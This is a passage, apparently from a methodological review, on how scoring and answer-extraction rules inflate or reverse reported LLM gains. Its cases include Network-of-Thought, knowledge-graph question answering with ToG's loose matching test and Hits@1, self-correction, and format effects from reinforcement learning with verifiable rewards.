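A scoring rule can also favour one method when every prompt specifies at least part of the answer format. *Reasoning Topology Matters* (Huang, 2026) compared three ways of organising a model's reasoning. Chain-of-thought is step-by-step reasoning in a single response. Tree-of-Thought explores several branches and keeps the best. Huang's method, Network-of-Thought, has the model build a graph of facts, subgoals and conclusions over about 12 calls. A last prompt then extracts an answer from the graph.

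The test used GPT-4o-mini and 300 HotpotQA questions. Huang scored the answers by normalised string match and also with an LLM judge.

| | String match | LLM judge | Share of judge-approved answers that passed string match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 86.3% | 95.7% | 90% |
| Tree-of-Thought | 72.3% | 88.0% | 82% |
| Network-of-Thought | 73.3% | 91.0% | 81% |

Chain-of-thought leads Network-of-Thought by 13.0 points under string match and by 4.7 under the judge. If the judge is right, the last column estimates s for each method, and string match missed about twice the share of correct answers for Network-of-Thought as for chain-of-thought. Huang explains that Network-of-Thought's answers were wordier or phrased differently.

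The judge may account for some of the narrowing. It checked only the answers that had failed string match, so it could raise a score but never lower one. If it accepted too many wrong answers, it would help Network-of-Thought more than chain-of-thought, because more Network-of-Thought answers reached it. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which had also written the answers.

Huang's main results table gives only string-match scores for the two older methods, but both string-match and judge scores for the new one, Network-of-Thought. Comparing Network-of-Thought's 91.0% from the judge with chain-of-thought's 86.3% from string match makes a 4.7-point deficit look like a 4.7-point lead. Huang does give the judge's scores for all three methods in the text and acknowledges that chain-of-thought is ahead. But Huang later states that Network-of-Thought has the highest judge accuracy on HotpotQA with all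 three models tested, which is false for GPT-4o-mini.

For the other two models, Network-of-Thought leads the better of the older methods under string match by 0.3 points with Llama-3.3-70B and 3.6 points with Qwen2.5-72B. The model-comparison table shows these leads as 16 and 18 points because it again compares the judge's scores for Network-of-Thought with string-match scores for the older methods.

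### A citation marker worth 38.5 points

The methods in the cases above probably differed somewhat in true accuracy. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) describes a case in which the true difference was zero. The study tests whether a model repeats a wrong answer, called a hint, that appeared earlier in the conversation.

In a synthetic test, the small model Qwen3-4B answered 100 questions under several conditions, giving 800 responses. Half of them followed a wrong hint. The prompt asked the model to cite its source with the marker "[S1]". When the model put the marker after its answer, the parser kept it as part of the answer, so the answer didn't match the gold answer.

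The parser scored 154 of 400 responses as correct without a hint and none of 400 with the wrong hint. The hint therefore seemed to lower accuracy by 38.5 points, the kind of effect the study was looking for. When Pagadala and colleagues read the responses, they found that every response scored as wrong contained the correct answer followed by the marker. They deleted the marker and ran the same parser again, and it scored all 800 responses as correct.

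In the notation above, a was 1 in both conditions, while s was 0.385 without the hint and 0 with it. The hint changed only how often the model included the marker.

The study's other scoring errors had smaller effects. In one run, the scorer rejected 12 answers from the model Nemotron. A later review found that six of these gave the right number with a unit or description, such as "115 students" where the gold list had only "115". Crediting those six would raise the score from 24 to 30 correct out of 36. In another experiment, Nemotron sometimes put the words "Exact answer:" in bold type, which the scorer didn't recognise. Removing the bold type raised the score from 21 to 25 correct out of 52 when the prompt contained the decisive passage, but didn't change the direction of any comparison.

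### Format repair mistaken for self-correction

Some prompting methods have the model review its first answer and revise it if necessary. Researchers judge such a method by comparing accuracy before and after the revision. The two sets of answers come from different prompts, so the extractor may miss more answers in one set than in the other.

*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) splits the change in accuracy by whether the extractor could read each answer.

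| First answer | Revised answer | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | Content: the model changed its answer |
| Unreadable | Readable | Format recovery: a correct revision adds a mark |
| Readable | Unreadable | Format loss: a correct first answer loses its mark |
| Unreadable | Unreadable | None |

The total change in measured accuracy is the content effect plus the recoveries minus the losses. Suppose a model revises its answers to 100 questions. Among the answers the extractor can read both before and after revision, two wrong ones become right and two right ones become wrong, so the content effect is zero. The extractor also finds nine correct answers where it had found none before, and can no longer read one answer that had been correct. These nine recoveries and one loss raise measured accuracy by 8 points.

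Chen and colleagues found this problem in their own early results. Their first prompts showed the answer format with a placeholder in angle brackets, and models sometimes copied the placeholder instead of filling it in. The review prompt also encouraged the model to redo the whole problem, which often used up the token limit. As a result, the scoring rule could not extract many of the revised answers, and self-correction seemed to make answers worse, as an influential earlier study had found.

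They then replaced the placeholder with a worked example, asked for short revisions and raised the token limits. Most of the remaining unreadable answers were now first answers rather than revisions, so self-correction seemed to help. In the eight combinations of model and task that they ran with both sets of prompts, the apparent effect of self-correction changed sign from one set to the other, while its effect on the content of the answers stayed small and stable.

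The main analysis covers 29 combinations of model, task and prompt wording, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. In the 12 combinations where at least 5% of the first answers were unreadable, format effects were significantly larger than content effects (p = 0.0017).

When a model's first answer is unreadable and its second is readable, the model may still have changed its answer. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the reasoning the model had already written and forced it to add a final answer in a readable form. Software allowed only the option letters for multiple-choice questions, and only digits and a few related characters for GSM8K problems. If self-correction had mostly repaired formats, this step should remove most of its apparent effect.

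Forcing a readable answer closed much of the gap between the total effect and the content effect in most combinations. The median reduction was 71% among combinations with enough unreadable answers to calculate it. The gap closed completely in two combinations, but part of it remained in the two with the largest apparent effects. Forcing an answer also requires a new, if small, request to the model, so the test can't prove that the model had already settled on that answer.

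The word "format" is also too narrow for some of these cases. If a response breaks off mid-calculation and the revision finishes it, the user gets a correct answer that the first response lacked. The second call helps the user here, but a higher token limit might have produced the same answer without any self-criticism.

Revision did change the content of answers from the two smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. They were far more likely than the larger models to change a readable answer, and more likely to make it worse. Chen and colleagues also tested two much larger models, including Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. The content effect was exactly zero in all five combinations, although total accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 points. But four of the five did not meet the study's own standard for inclusion, because more than a quarter of the answers in at least one round were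 unreadable.

Chen and colleagues also reran a published method that asks the model to revise its answer only if it isn't confident. Using the original prompts and extraction code on 400 GSM8K questions with two Qwen models, they did not reproduce the published gain, and the content effect was close to zero. The original result came from a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI has since withdrawn, so nobody can check whether the gain came from better answers or from answers that were easier for the code to extract.

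## Different scoring rules for different methods in knowledge-graph question answering

Most of the comparisons so far applied one rule to every method. Papers on knowledge-graph question answering sometimes compare scores that come from different rules, either because they score their baselines differently from their own method or because they copy the baselines' scores from older papers. Readers can't see this in the tables, because the measure is called Hits@1 under every rule.

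### Answers from memory and answers from a graph

In knowledge-graph question answering, the gold answers are names from a knowledge graph, the kind of database that Canedo used. WebQSP has 1,639 test questions, most of which take one or two facts to answer. CWQ has 3,531 harder questions, made by combining and extending WebQSP questions. Each question in SimpleQuestions comes from a single fact. All three benchmarks use Freebase, a large general-purpose graph.

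A language model can answer these questions from memory, or it can search the graph first. *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search method called ToG. It starts from the people, places or things named in the question. The model chooses up to three relations to follow, then up to three of the entities they lead to, and judges whether it can answer yet. If it can't, it goes one step further. After three steps without success, it answers from memory.

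In *Delegate or Pay*, Terrenzi and Ayvaz (2026) divide the work between two models. The navigator plans the search, and a second model reads the long lists of relations and records that the search returns.

These methods write their answers in different forms. One of Sun and colleagues' examples asks for the home state of the team whose fight song is "Renegade". A model with a direct prompt wrote "Florida", which is wrong, while ToG wrote two sentences about the Pittsburgh Steelers that ended with Pennsylvania. Terrenzi and Ayvaz's agent puts a name, or a list of names, in braces. *LLM-Based Discriminative Reasoning for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents READS, in which the model only chooses a position in the retrieved part of the graph, and a program lists every entity there. The graph method therefore gives the long answer in some papers and the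 short one in others.

### The matching test in ToG's code

Sun and colleagues call their measure "exact match accuracy (Hits@1)", and they left an earlier study out of their comparison because it didn't use standard exact match. But the test in their public code (IDEA-FinAI's *ToG*), which Terrenzi and Ayvaz describe in an appendix, is much looser. It puts the answer and the gold names in lower case, removes the spaces, and accepts the answer if it contains a gold name or is contained in one. Removing the spaces also removes the boundaries between words. If the gold answer is "Isis", the response "I think this is Osiris" passes because "this is" becomes "thisis", which contains "isis".

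Terrenzi and Ayvaz apply this test to the text inside the braces in their agent's response. They don't say how they handle responses without braces or refusals in words. The table below shows the test's results on invented responses to another of Sun and colleagues' example questions, which asks who influenced Arthur Miller and was himself influenced by Lucian. The gold answer is "William Shakespeare".

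| Text that reaches the test | Correct? | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shakespeare" | yes | 1 | the gold name contains it |
| "William" | no | 1 | the gold name contains it |
| "Shakespeare influenced Miller" | yes | 0 | neither string contains the other |
| "Henrik Ibsen or William Shakespeare" | no | 1 | it contains the gold name |
| "I don't know" | no | 0 | neither string contains the other |
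| nothing at all | no | 1 | every string contains the empty string |

The test can therefore favour methods that write either short or long answers. A short answer, such as a surname, can pass because it is part of the gold name. A sentence that gives only the surname usually fails because it is too long to be part of the gold name, but a sentence can also pass by mentioning the gold name without choosing it as the answer.

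In the "Renegade" example, whether an answer passes can depend on the gold name. Sun and colleagues print the correct answer as "Pittsburgh Pennsylvania". If that were the only gold name, ToG's two sentences would fail because neither contains those two words side by side. The bare answers "Pennsylvania" and "Pittsburgh" would both pass, although Pittsburgh is not a state.

Gold answers from a graph can also favour methods that read the same graph. Another question from Sun and colleagues asks for the spring training stadium of the Philadelphia Phillies, a baseball team. The gold answer is "Bright House Field", an outdated name taken from Freebase. ToG found that name in the graph, so its answer matched. Direct prompting and step-by-step reasoning both gave "Spectrum Field", which Sun and colleagues list as the actual answer. That answer would fail any matching test against the gold answer.

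### Marks for blank answers

The last row of the table describes a real fault in ToG's code. Terrenzi and Ayvaz report that the code counts an empty answer as a match. They changed this one rule before using the code, so that empty answers are marked wrong.

The fault could have reversed one of their results. They tested several models as the navigator on WebQSP and reported how often each gave no answer because it abstained or reached its limit on calls, tokens or time. The last column of this table adds those cases to the score, assuming each left an empty string.

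| Navigator | Score | No answer | Score if blanks count as matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 88.7% | 1.3% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, reasoning on | 70.0% | 10.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, reasoning off | 57.4% | 28.7% | 86.1% |

Turning on the small model's reasoning mode raises its score by 12.6 points. If blanks counted as matches, turning it on would seem to lower the score by 5.6 points, and the small model without reasoning would score within 4 points of a model with 160 times as many parameters. Counting blanks as matches helps the methods that fail most often the most.

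The fault's effect on published ToG scores is unknown. It can affect only methods that sometimes return nothing, and a plain language model nearly always writes something, even when it doesn't answer the question. The fault would therefore tend to favour search methods that can stop without an answer.

### What Hits@1 counts

Hits@1 originally measured the share of questions whose top-ranked answer was correct. Language models often return an unranked list or a sentence, so researchers have adapted the measure in different ways. Let A be the list of answers a method returns and G the set of gold answers.

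- First answer: the method gets a mark if the first item of A is in G.
- Any answer: the method gets a mark if at least one item of A is in G.
- Random answer: a program draws one item of A and gives a mark if it is in G. The expected mark is the share of A that is correct.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the first two with a question whose gold answer is "apple". The second row of the table reorders their list, and the last row gives a single answer.

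| Response | First answer | Any answer | Random answer, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pear, apple, banana" | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "apple, pear, banana" | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "apple" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They regard the first-answer version as correct and call the random version a miscalculation. They are right for a ranked list, but the order of items in an unordered set is arbitrary, and the first-answer version depends on that order. The random version does not, and it also removes the reward for long lists.

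The choice affects how Xu and colleagues' own method, READS, compares with RoG, an older method in which the model plans a path through the graph before retrieving facts. RoG's published Hits@1 scores were 85.7% on WebQSP and 62.6% on CWQ. Xu and colleagues state that these figures were miscalculated, and refer to a reply from its author. In their rerun, RoG scored 79.5% and 56.7%. READS scored 84.0% on WebQSP, 1.7 points below RoG's published score but 4.5 points above the rerun. On CWQ, READS scored 80.2%, higher than both RoG scores.

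Part of RoG's drop may come from the rerun rather than the formula. Scoring the same saved responses with both formulas would have separated the two effects.

The same table still mixes scoring rules. Its WebQSP score for ToG with GPT-4, 82.6%, is copied from Sun and colleagues. ToG's matching test would accept "pear, apple, banana", which Xu and colleagues use as an example of a response that should score zero. A stricter rule would probably lower ToG's score, so the copied figure may understate READS's lead. Even a shared rule would not isolate the effect of the search methods, because READS uses a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters and ToG used GPT-4 without additional training.

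### KG-R1 and a judge for the baselines

*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces KG-R1, a small model trained to search a graph over several turns. The paper compares it with other graph methods and with models that answer from memory, either directly or after step-by-step reasoning.

Only the models without a graph are scored by an LLM judge. The stated reason is that their output differs in format from the gold answers. These models write lists such as Answers: ["answer1", "answer2"], and they produce entity names from memory, so the spelling may differ from the graph's. A program first extracts the names from the list. The judge then receives the question, the gold names and the extracted names, and decides for each gold name whether the model gave the same real-world entity at the same level of detail. The judge is GPT-4o mini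 according to the main text but GPT-5 mini according to the appendix.

KG-R1 writes its answer between answer tags. A program extracts the text, normalises it, removes duplicates and links the names to entities in the graph. The paper defines Hits@1 as 1 if the gold answer "appears in the single search", which could mean the first answer or any of them. For training, the paper defines it differently, giving a mark if the predicted answer is "included in" the gold set. Read literally, this would require every item in a list to be correct, which is stricter than all three versions above.

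The judge and ToG's matching test can score the same answer differently. If the gold names are "Shia Islam" and "Sunni Islam", the judge is instructed to reject "Islam" as too general, but ToG's test accepts it because it is part of both names. Both accept "Apple" for "Apple Inc.". Unlike ToG's test, a judge can also accept an alias that shares no text with the gold name.

On WebQSP, Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.4% with direct questions and 17.3% with step-by-step reasoning, while KG-R1, built on a 3-billion-parameter model, scored 82.8%. No plausible scoring error explains a gap of more than 60 points. The judge probably helps the baselines, because a string test would reject more of their correct answers. KG-R1 had a large advantage unrelated to scoring, because it searched a small graph that the developers built for each question, working outwards from both the entities in the question and the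 gold answers.

The mixed scoring matters more for anyone reusing the baseline figures. For Qwen2.5-7B without a graph, Xu and colleagues report 28.4% on the same WebQSP test set and 25.9% on CWQ. The KG-R1 comparison has 16.6% for direct questions on CWQ, 9 points lower, and its WebQSP figure is 7 points lower. The prompts may differ as well as the scoring, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the gaps. A new method could look 7 points better on WebQSP only because its developers copied the lower baseline.

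The judge also can't credit an answer that the first program failed to extract. With the step-by-step prompt, the model has to write its reasoning before the list, which gives it more opportunity to break the format. Step-by-step reasoning scores 4 points lower than direct questions here, and format errors might explain some of that gap, although weaker reasoning would have the same effect. With the much larger Qwen3-235B, step-by-step reasoning scores higher, at 26.9% compared with 24.0% for direct questions.

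### Copied scores and a controlled rerun

Terrenzi and Ayvaz warn that the published scores in their results table come from other models and, in part, from other test samples and answer-matching rules. Few readers of such a table could guess how much this matters. These are some of the scores that different groups have published for ToG, including one that Terrenzi and Ayvaz list from the developers of another graph method, Search-on-Graph (SoG):

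| Who ran ToG | Model | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | ChatGPT | 76.2% | 57.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4 | 82.6% | 67.6% |
| SoG's developers | GPT-4o | 80.2% | 48.9% |
| KG-R1's developers | Qwen2.5-72B | 74.5% | 43.2% |
| KG-R1's developers | Qwen3-235B | 75.7% | 39.8% |
| Terrenzi and Ayvaz | GLM-5.3-Flash | 71.8% | 54.7% |

The CWQ scores span almost 28 points. GPT-4o scored 18.7 points lower than GPT-4, although it is the newer model. The model, the copy of the graph, the way each group ran the code and the matching rule may all have contributed, but their effects can't be separated from the table. Terrenzi and Ayvaz's agent scored 81.6% on CWQ, which puts it 14.0 or 32.7 points ahead of ToG, depending on which published ToG score is used.

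Even the original paper gives conflicting scores for ToG. Sun and colleagues also tested ToG-R, a version that uses less computation by choosing entities at random. In two of their tables, ToG scores 67.6% and ToG-R 69.5% on CWQ with GPT-4, but in a third the scores are swapped. Xu and colleagues copied the 67.6% figure, as did Terrenzi and Ayvaz.

To get a fair comparison, Terrenzi and Ayvaz ran three methods themselves, with the same model, graph, questions and matching test. They used ToG's released code but rebuilt SoG from its paper, because SoG's code is not public. GrailQA, the third benchmark in this table, is another set of questions about Freebase.

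| | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA | SimpleQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToG | 71.8% | 54.7% | 66.7% | 49.7% |
| SoG, rebuilt | 90.4% | 79.4% | 86.2% | 73.9% |
| Terrenzi and Ayvaz's agent | 89.7% | 81.6% | 87.4% | 73.9% |

They write that differences in these runs can only come from the method. This is true of the scores, but a method also affects how its answers are written, and the matching test treats a bare name, a list and a sentence differently. Scoring is unlikely to account for most of an 18-to-27-point gap, but it could easily account for the agent's 2.2-point lead over SoG on CWQ, even though that lead is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

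### Questions with hundreds of correct answers

Terrenzi and Ayvaz then checked the SimpleQuestions scores. Each question in that benchmark comes from one fact, and only the answer in that fact counts as correct. But a question like "name a film directed by X" has several correct answers if X directed several films. So they calculated a second score, Valid Hits@1, which accepts any entity that the graph links to the subject of the question by the right relation.

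Their agent missed the single gold answer on 261 of the 1,000 questions. On 168 of those (64%), its answer was still valid. Nearly all of the difference came from questions with many possible answers:

| Entities in the agent's largest search result | Questions | Hits@1 | Valid Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 710 | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 6–100 | 134 | 64.2% | 81.3% |
| More than 100 | 156 | 9.0% | 80.8% |

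In the last row, Hits@1 mostly measures whether the agent happened to name the film that the annotator had in mind.

The 739 hits have the opposite problem, because 230 of them were lists that contained the gold name. A method that lists every film by a director will always score a hit, while one that names a single correct film will usually miss. Whether the list deserves credit depends on whether the question asks for one film or all of them, and neither score accounts for this difference.

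Valid Hits@1 counts only the first entity the agent returns, and the agent scored 87.6% on it. Of those 876 valid answers, 168 were misses under the original rule and 708 were hits. The other 31 hits under the original rule had a first answer that was not valid. ToG and SoG return only text, so Terrenzi and Ayvaz scored them with a looser check, which passes a response if ToG's matching test finds the name of any valid entity. When they applied this check to the same responses from their own agent, its score rose from 87.6% to 92.0%, 0.5 points behind SoG. SoG's lead would have been 4.9 points if they had used Valid Hits@1 for their agent and the looser check for SoG.

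| | Single gold answer | Any valid name | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToG | 49.7% | 79.4% | 29.7 points |
| SoG, rebuilt | 73.9% | 92.5% | 18.6 points |
| Terrenzi and Ayvaz's agent | 73.9% | 92.0% | 18.1 points |

ToG's gap to the agent shrinks from 24.2 points under the original rule to 12.6 under the second. The model, the graph and the responses are the same in both columns, so the change comes entirely from which answers count as correct. ToG may have lost more under the original rule because it keeps at most three entities per step, and so can rarely list all of a director's films. The remaining gap is still large, and ToG made 2.6 times as many errors as the agent under the second rule, compared with 1.9 times as many under the original.

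The agent also lost marks on CWQ because of faulty questions and gold answers. Terrenzi and Ayvaz read 50 of its wrong answers and found that in 26 cases the gold answer or the question was at fault, or the agent's answer was also correct. For example, one question asks for the actor Charlie Hunnam's most recent film. The gold answer is *Pacific Rim*, but the agent gave a later film, *Crimson Peak*. They didn't review wrong answers from ToG or SoG, so the sample doesn't show whether these faults lowered the three methods' scores equally.

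According to Terrenzi and Ayvaz, an earlier audit by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that about half of the gold answers it sampled from WebQSP and CWQ were incorrect. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also built a benchmark, KGQAGen-10k, in which a program checks each gold answer by running a query on the graph. They tested ToG, RoG, two other graph methods and several plain language models on it and scored them both by exact match and with a language model that compares meanings.

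## How training can raise scores by changing where answers are written

Comparing a model before and after training has the same weakness as comparing two prompts. If training changes where the model writes its answers, the extractor may find more of them, which raises the score even if the answers are no better.

### Why a checkable reward teaches a format

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model writes several responses to each problem, a reward program gives each response a mark of 1 or 0, and the training software makes responses with above-average marks more likely. The reward program has to find the answer before it can check it. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in \boxed{}, and the reward program looks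 for it there.

GRPO, a common training method of this kind, gives each response an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model writes 16 responses to one problem. Four give the correct answer in a box, four give the same answer in a plain sentence, and eight are wrong. Only the boxed correct answers earn a reward, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each boxed correct response gets an advantage of +1.73, and each of the other twelve gets −0.58. Training therefore discourages a correct answer in a plain sentence just as strongly as a wrong answer.

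According to *Same Answer, New Box*, Xiaomi's developers saw their own model spend its first steps of reinforcement learning mainly adapting to the answer extractor.

### Reported gain and format gain

*Same Answer, New Box*, from October 2026, measures how much of a model's apparent improvement comes from this effect. It uses pairs of released models, each consisting of a base model and the model that developers trained from it by RLVR, with no other training in between. Both models answer the same questions, and two extractors process the same outputs. One is a harness extractor, h, copied from public code. The other is the study's own six-step extractor, called the fixed extractor and written ω, which looks for an answer in a box and then in the text. The study defines:

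- reported gain: g_rep = acc(trained, h) − acc(base, h)
- fixed-extractor gain: g_fix = acc(trained, ω) − acc(base, ω)
- format gain: D = g_rep − g_fix
- format share: D / g_rep

One example comes from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When asked for a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s," and the trained model ended with "Anna's average speed is \boxed{B}." Both answers are correct, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers misses the base model's.

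Over 500 such questions, the box-only extractor reported a gain of 30.6 points, and the fixed extractor found 9.8. The format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain. Other extractors gave quite different gains on the same outputs:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | the last \boxed{} | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | the last \boxed{}, otherwise the whole response | +30.6 |
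| Fixed extractor | \boxed{}, then stated answers in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | \boxed{}, then phrases, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | a line with "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Even a gain of 9.8 points is probably too high. The fixed extractor missed the 43 correct base-model answers mentioned earlier, which amount to 8.6 points. It scored the base model at 78.4%, while Qwen2.5-Math's extractor scored it at 87.0%. Both extractors scored the trained model at about 88%. Language models that read the responses to 80 of these questions found both models 90% accurate. The true gain on this test may be close to zero.

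### Results for four pairs of 7B models

The study tested seven pairs on eight benchmarks with two prompts. One prompt included an instruction to put the answer in \boxed{}, and the other had no format instruction, although the Qwen2.5-Math models still received a \boxed{} instruction by default. The study scored the outputs with nine harness extractors.

The main result covers three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. The models were trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so developers may take a gain on these broader tests as a sign that the training carries over to other subjects. The study pooled the 46 comparisons that showed a clear gain under the harness extractor and in which the fixed extractor could extract answers from enough of both models' outputs. These comparisons come from four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each,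 three pairs built on Qwen models and one on Mistral-7B.

The average gain was 22.5 points with the harness extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. The pooled format share (total format gain divided by total reported gain) was 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 87%.

This is because the base models mostly stated their answers in the text without boxing them. Across six of the seven pairs, the base models boxed 26.6% of their readable multiple-choice answers on these benchmarks, while the trained models boxed 58.3%. On the free-form mathematics problems of MATH-500 and GSM8K, both groups boxed about 96% of their answers, and box-only extractors showed almost no format gain.

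The fixed extractor was built for this study, so a bias in it could have produced the result. As a check, the study replaced the extractor's readings with those of the language models described earlier, which gave a format share of 77%. The sample of responses they read is too small to show whether this differs from the fixed extractor's 82%. Where the fixed extractor had found no answer, the language models found a correct one in 52% of responses from trained models and 39% from base models, so the fixed extractor slightly understated the trained models' improvement. No person has checked the readings.

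The share is 79% when the prompt asks for a boxed answer and 86% when it doesn't. It falls to 75% if the pool includes every readable comparison with a nonzero reported gain.

For each combination of pair, benchmark and prompt, the study also compared the largest and smallest gains measured by the harness extractors on identical outputs. The median difference was 15 points. Part of this comes from applying simple-evals' extractors to prompts that never asked for their "Answer:" line. In 14 of 25 readable comparisons on broader multiple-choice tests, the trained model scored exactly 0% under simple-evals. Without its two extractors, the median difference is 9.6 points, still more than twice the average gain measured with the fixed extractor in the main result.

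### Why the 82% may not apply elsewhere

The 82% is not an estimate for published scores, because the prompts were written for the study and 97.6% of the reported gain comes from extractors that check the box first, on benchmarks where their developers don't use them that way. The format share was 56% for Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, which also takes letters from the text, and 85% and 83% for the two box-based extractors.

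Developers have published gains for some of the same models. The table compares those gains with the study's results for the prompt that asks for a boxed answer.

| Base model and benchmark | Published gain | Fixed extractor | Box only | Qwen2.5-Math's extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MMLU | 18.6 | 3.8 | 31.8 | −12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 8.4 | 5.8 | 28.4 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 3.8 | 2.4 | 15.6 | 1.0 |

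The published gains are all much smaller than the box-only gains, but the first is much larger than the fixed extractor's. The evaluations used different questions, prompts and settings, so this table can't show how much of a published gain is format gain. The format gain could be substantial in some cases, because 13 of the 17 multiple-choice results that the study surveyed came from extracting answers from generated text.

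The fixed extractor can also fail. In a pilot with a Llama-3.1-8B pair, measured accuracy on 100 questions fell by 19 points after training because many answers were no longer in the places this extractor checks. Among the responses it could read, the trained model was right 75.5% of the time and the base model 73.8%. The MATH extractor showed no change because it couldn't read either model's answers. The study's rule about readable outputs would exclude this pair from the main result, but a researcher who used the fixed extractor without such a rule could mistake a change of format for a loss of ability.

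The most important limit on this finding comes from a larger pair of models, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained by a method called DAPO, for which the format share was only 2.1% (confidence interval −18.5% to 19.9%). The gain measured with the fixed extractor was almost as large as the gain measured with the harness extractors.

This pair lacked the difference in format that produced the earlier result. When the prompt asked for a box, the 32B base model used one in 99.2% of its outputs, compared with 42.2% for the base models in the main result. Without that request, the trained model used a box in 14.8%. Under a rule set before these outputs were generated, a share below 40% would limit the study's main finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. That restriction is sensible for now, but the larger pair also differs in its training method and comes from another laboratory, so model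 size may not explain the different result.

### Rewarding the box alone

Another way to study the effect is to train a model on the format and ignore whether its answers are correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B by giving full reward to any response with something inside \boxed{}. After 300 training steps, the model's score on MATH-500 had risen 13.8 points from 49.4%, about half the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers. The fraction depends on when training stops, since the model trained on format had gained 22 points after 150 steps.

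Better extraction alone could account for most of the 13.8-point gain. Before training, the scorer could parse 78.9% of the responses. Dividing the score by this share, as in Do et al., gives 49.4/0.789 = 62.6%, a gain of 13.2 points. That estimate is too high if the unparsed responses were less accurate than the parsed ones.

Training also made the model write code more often. At first, 65% of its responses contained Python code, which the model could not run. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. After 150 steps of training on format, 93% of responses contained code. The model answered a net 110 more of the 500 problems correctly, and 83 of that net gain came from 152 problems on which it had switched from prose to code.

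When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only in responses without Python, the score no longer improved. They take this as evidence that code caused much of the gain. But better formatting could still have raised the score, because the new reward also discouraged Python, the model's more successful way of solving problems, and that loss could have cancelled out the formatting gain. Separating the two effects would require knowing how many of the 152 responses were unreadable before training.

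The model also gained 21.4 points when the rewards were random, so a large gain on this benchmark doesn't require a format reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes three competing explanations. Clipping, a feature of GRPO, may strengthen habits the model already has, the model may have seen the test problems before, or strong models may improve for some other reason. The second explanation has some support, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The review leaves the question open. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly gained little from random or format rewards, and some got worse, so the result for one Qwen model should not be taken as typical.

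### Low starting scores in seven papers

A gain can also look too large because the reported score before training is too low. In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, about seven popular reinforcement learning papers. These included *Spurious Rewards*, three papers that rewarded a model's own confidence, and one that studied training on a single example. In most of the seven, the starting score was well below the one in Qwen's official releases or in independent evaluations. In several, the trained model scored lower than the base model did in those other evaluations.

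Chandak and colleagues name several possible causes, including wrong output formats, poor answer parsing, unsuitable sampling temperatures and short length limits. Their essay doesn't measure how much format contributes.

The essay's method can show that a starting score is suspicious, but not how much the model really improved, because a better evaluation might raise the trained model's score too. The essay compares scores published by different groups without rerunning the models, although Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, describe it as an attempted replication. Some of Qwen's official scores also come from prompts with solved examples, and the essay concedes that comparing them with scores from prompts without examples is not fully fair.

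The only response that seems to have come from any of the seven papers' authors is a follow-up post, the Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. It accompanied the full paper in June 2025. The team acknowledges that different prompts produce different starting scores, but reports that its findings hold across several prompts. The paper gives these results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any training:

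| Prompt | Responses the scorer could parse | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 78.9% | 49.4% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 72.1% | 55.8% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo's prompt | 85.4% | 63.2% |
| Prompt from an independent evaluation | 93.1% | 61.6% |
| Latin placeholder text | 84.1% | 68.8% |

Changing to SimpleRL-Zoo's prompt raised the score by 13.8 points, the same gain as 300 steps of training on format. Better parsing can't explain all of these differences, because the "Math Problem:" prompt produced fewer parseable responses than the default but a higher score. The placeholder text, which contains no mention of mathematics or boxes, produced the highest score.

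The follow-up only partly answers the essay. Shao and colleagues report that training with the first three prompts led to similar final scores. Training that rewarded correct answers brought the score under the default prompt to 78.5%. If the model had started at 63.2% and reached the same score, the gain would be about 15 points instead of 29. Training would still help, but a different prompt could have produced about half of the reported gain.

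### Whether learning a format is an improvement

For someone whose software reads answers from \boxed{}, a model that reliably uses the box is better than one that doesn't, because the software can't find a correct answer written elsewhere. That user may not care whether a failure came from the reasoning or the format. For them, the strict score is the relevant one, and the format gain is a real benefit.

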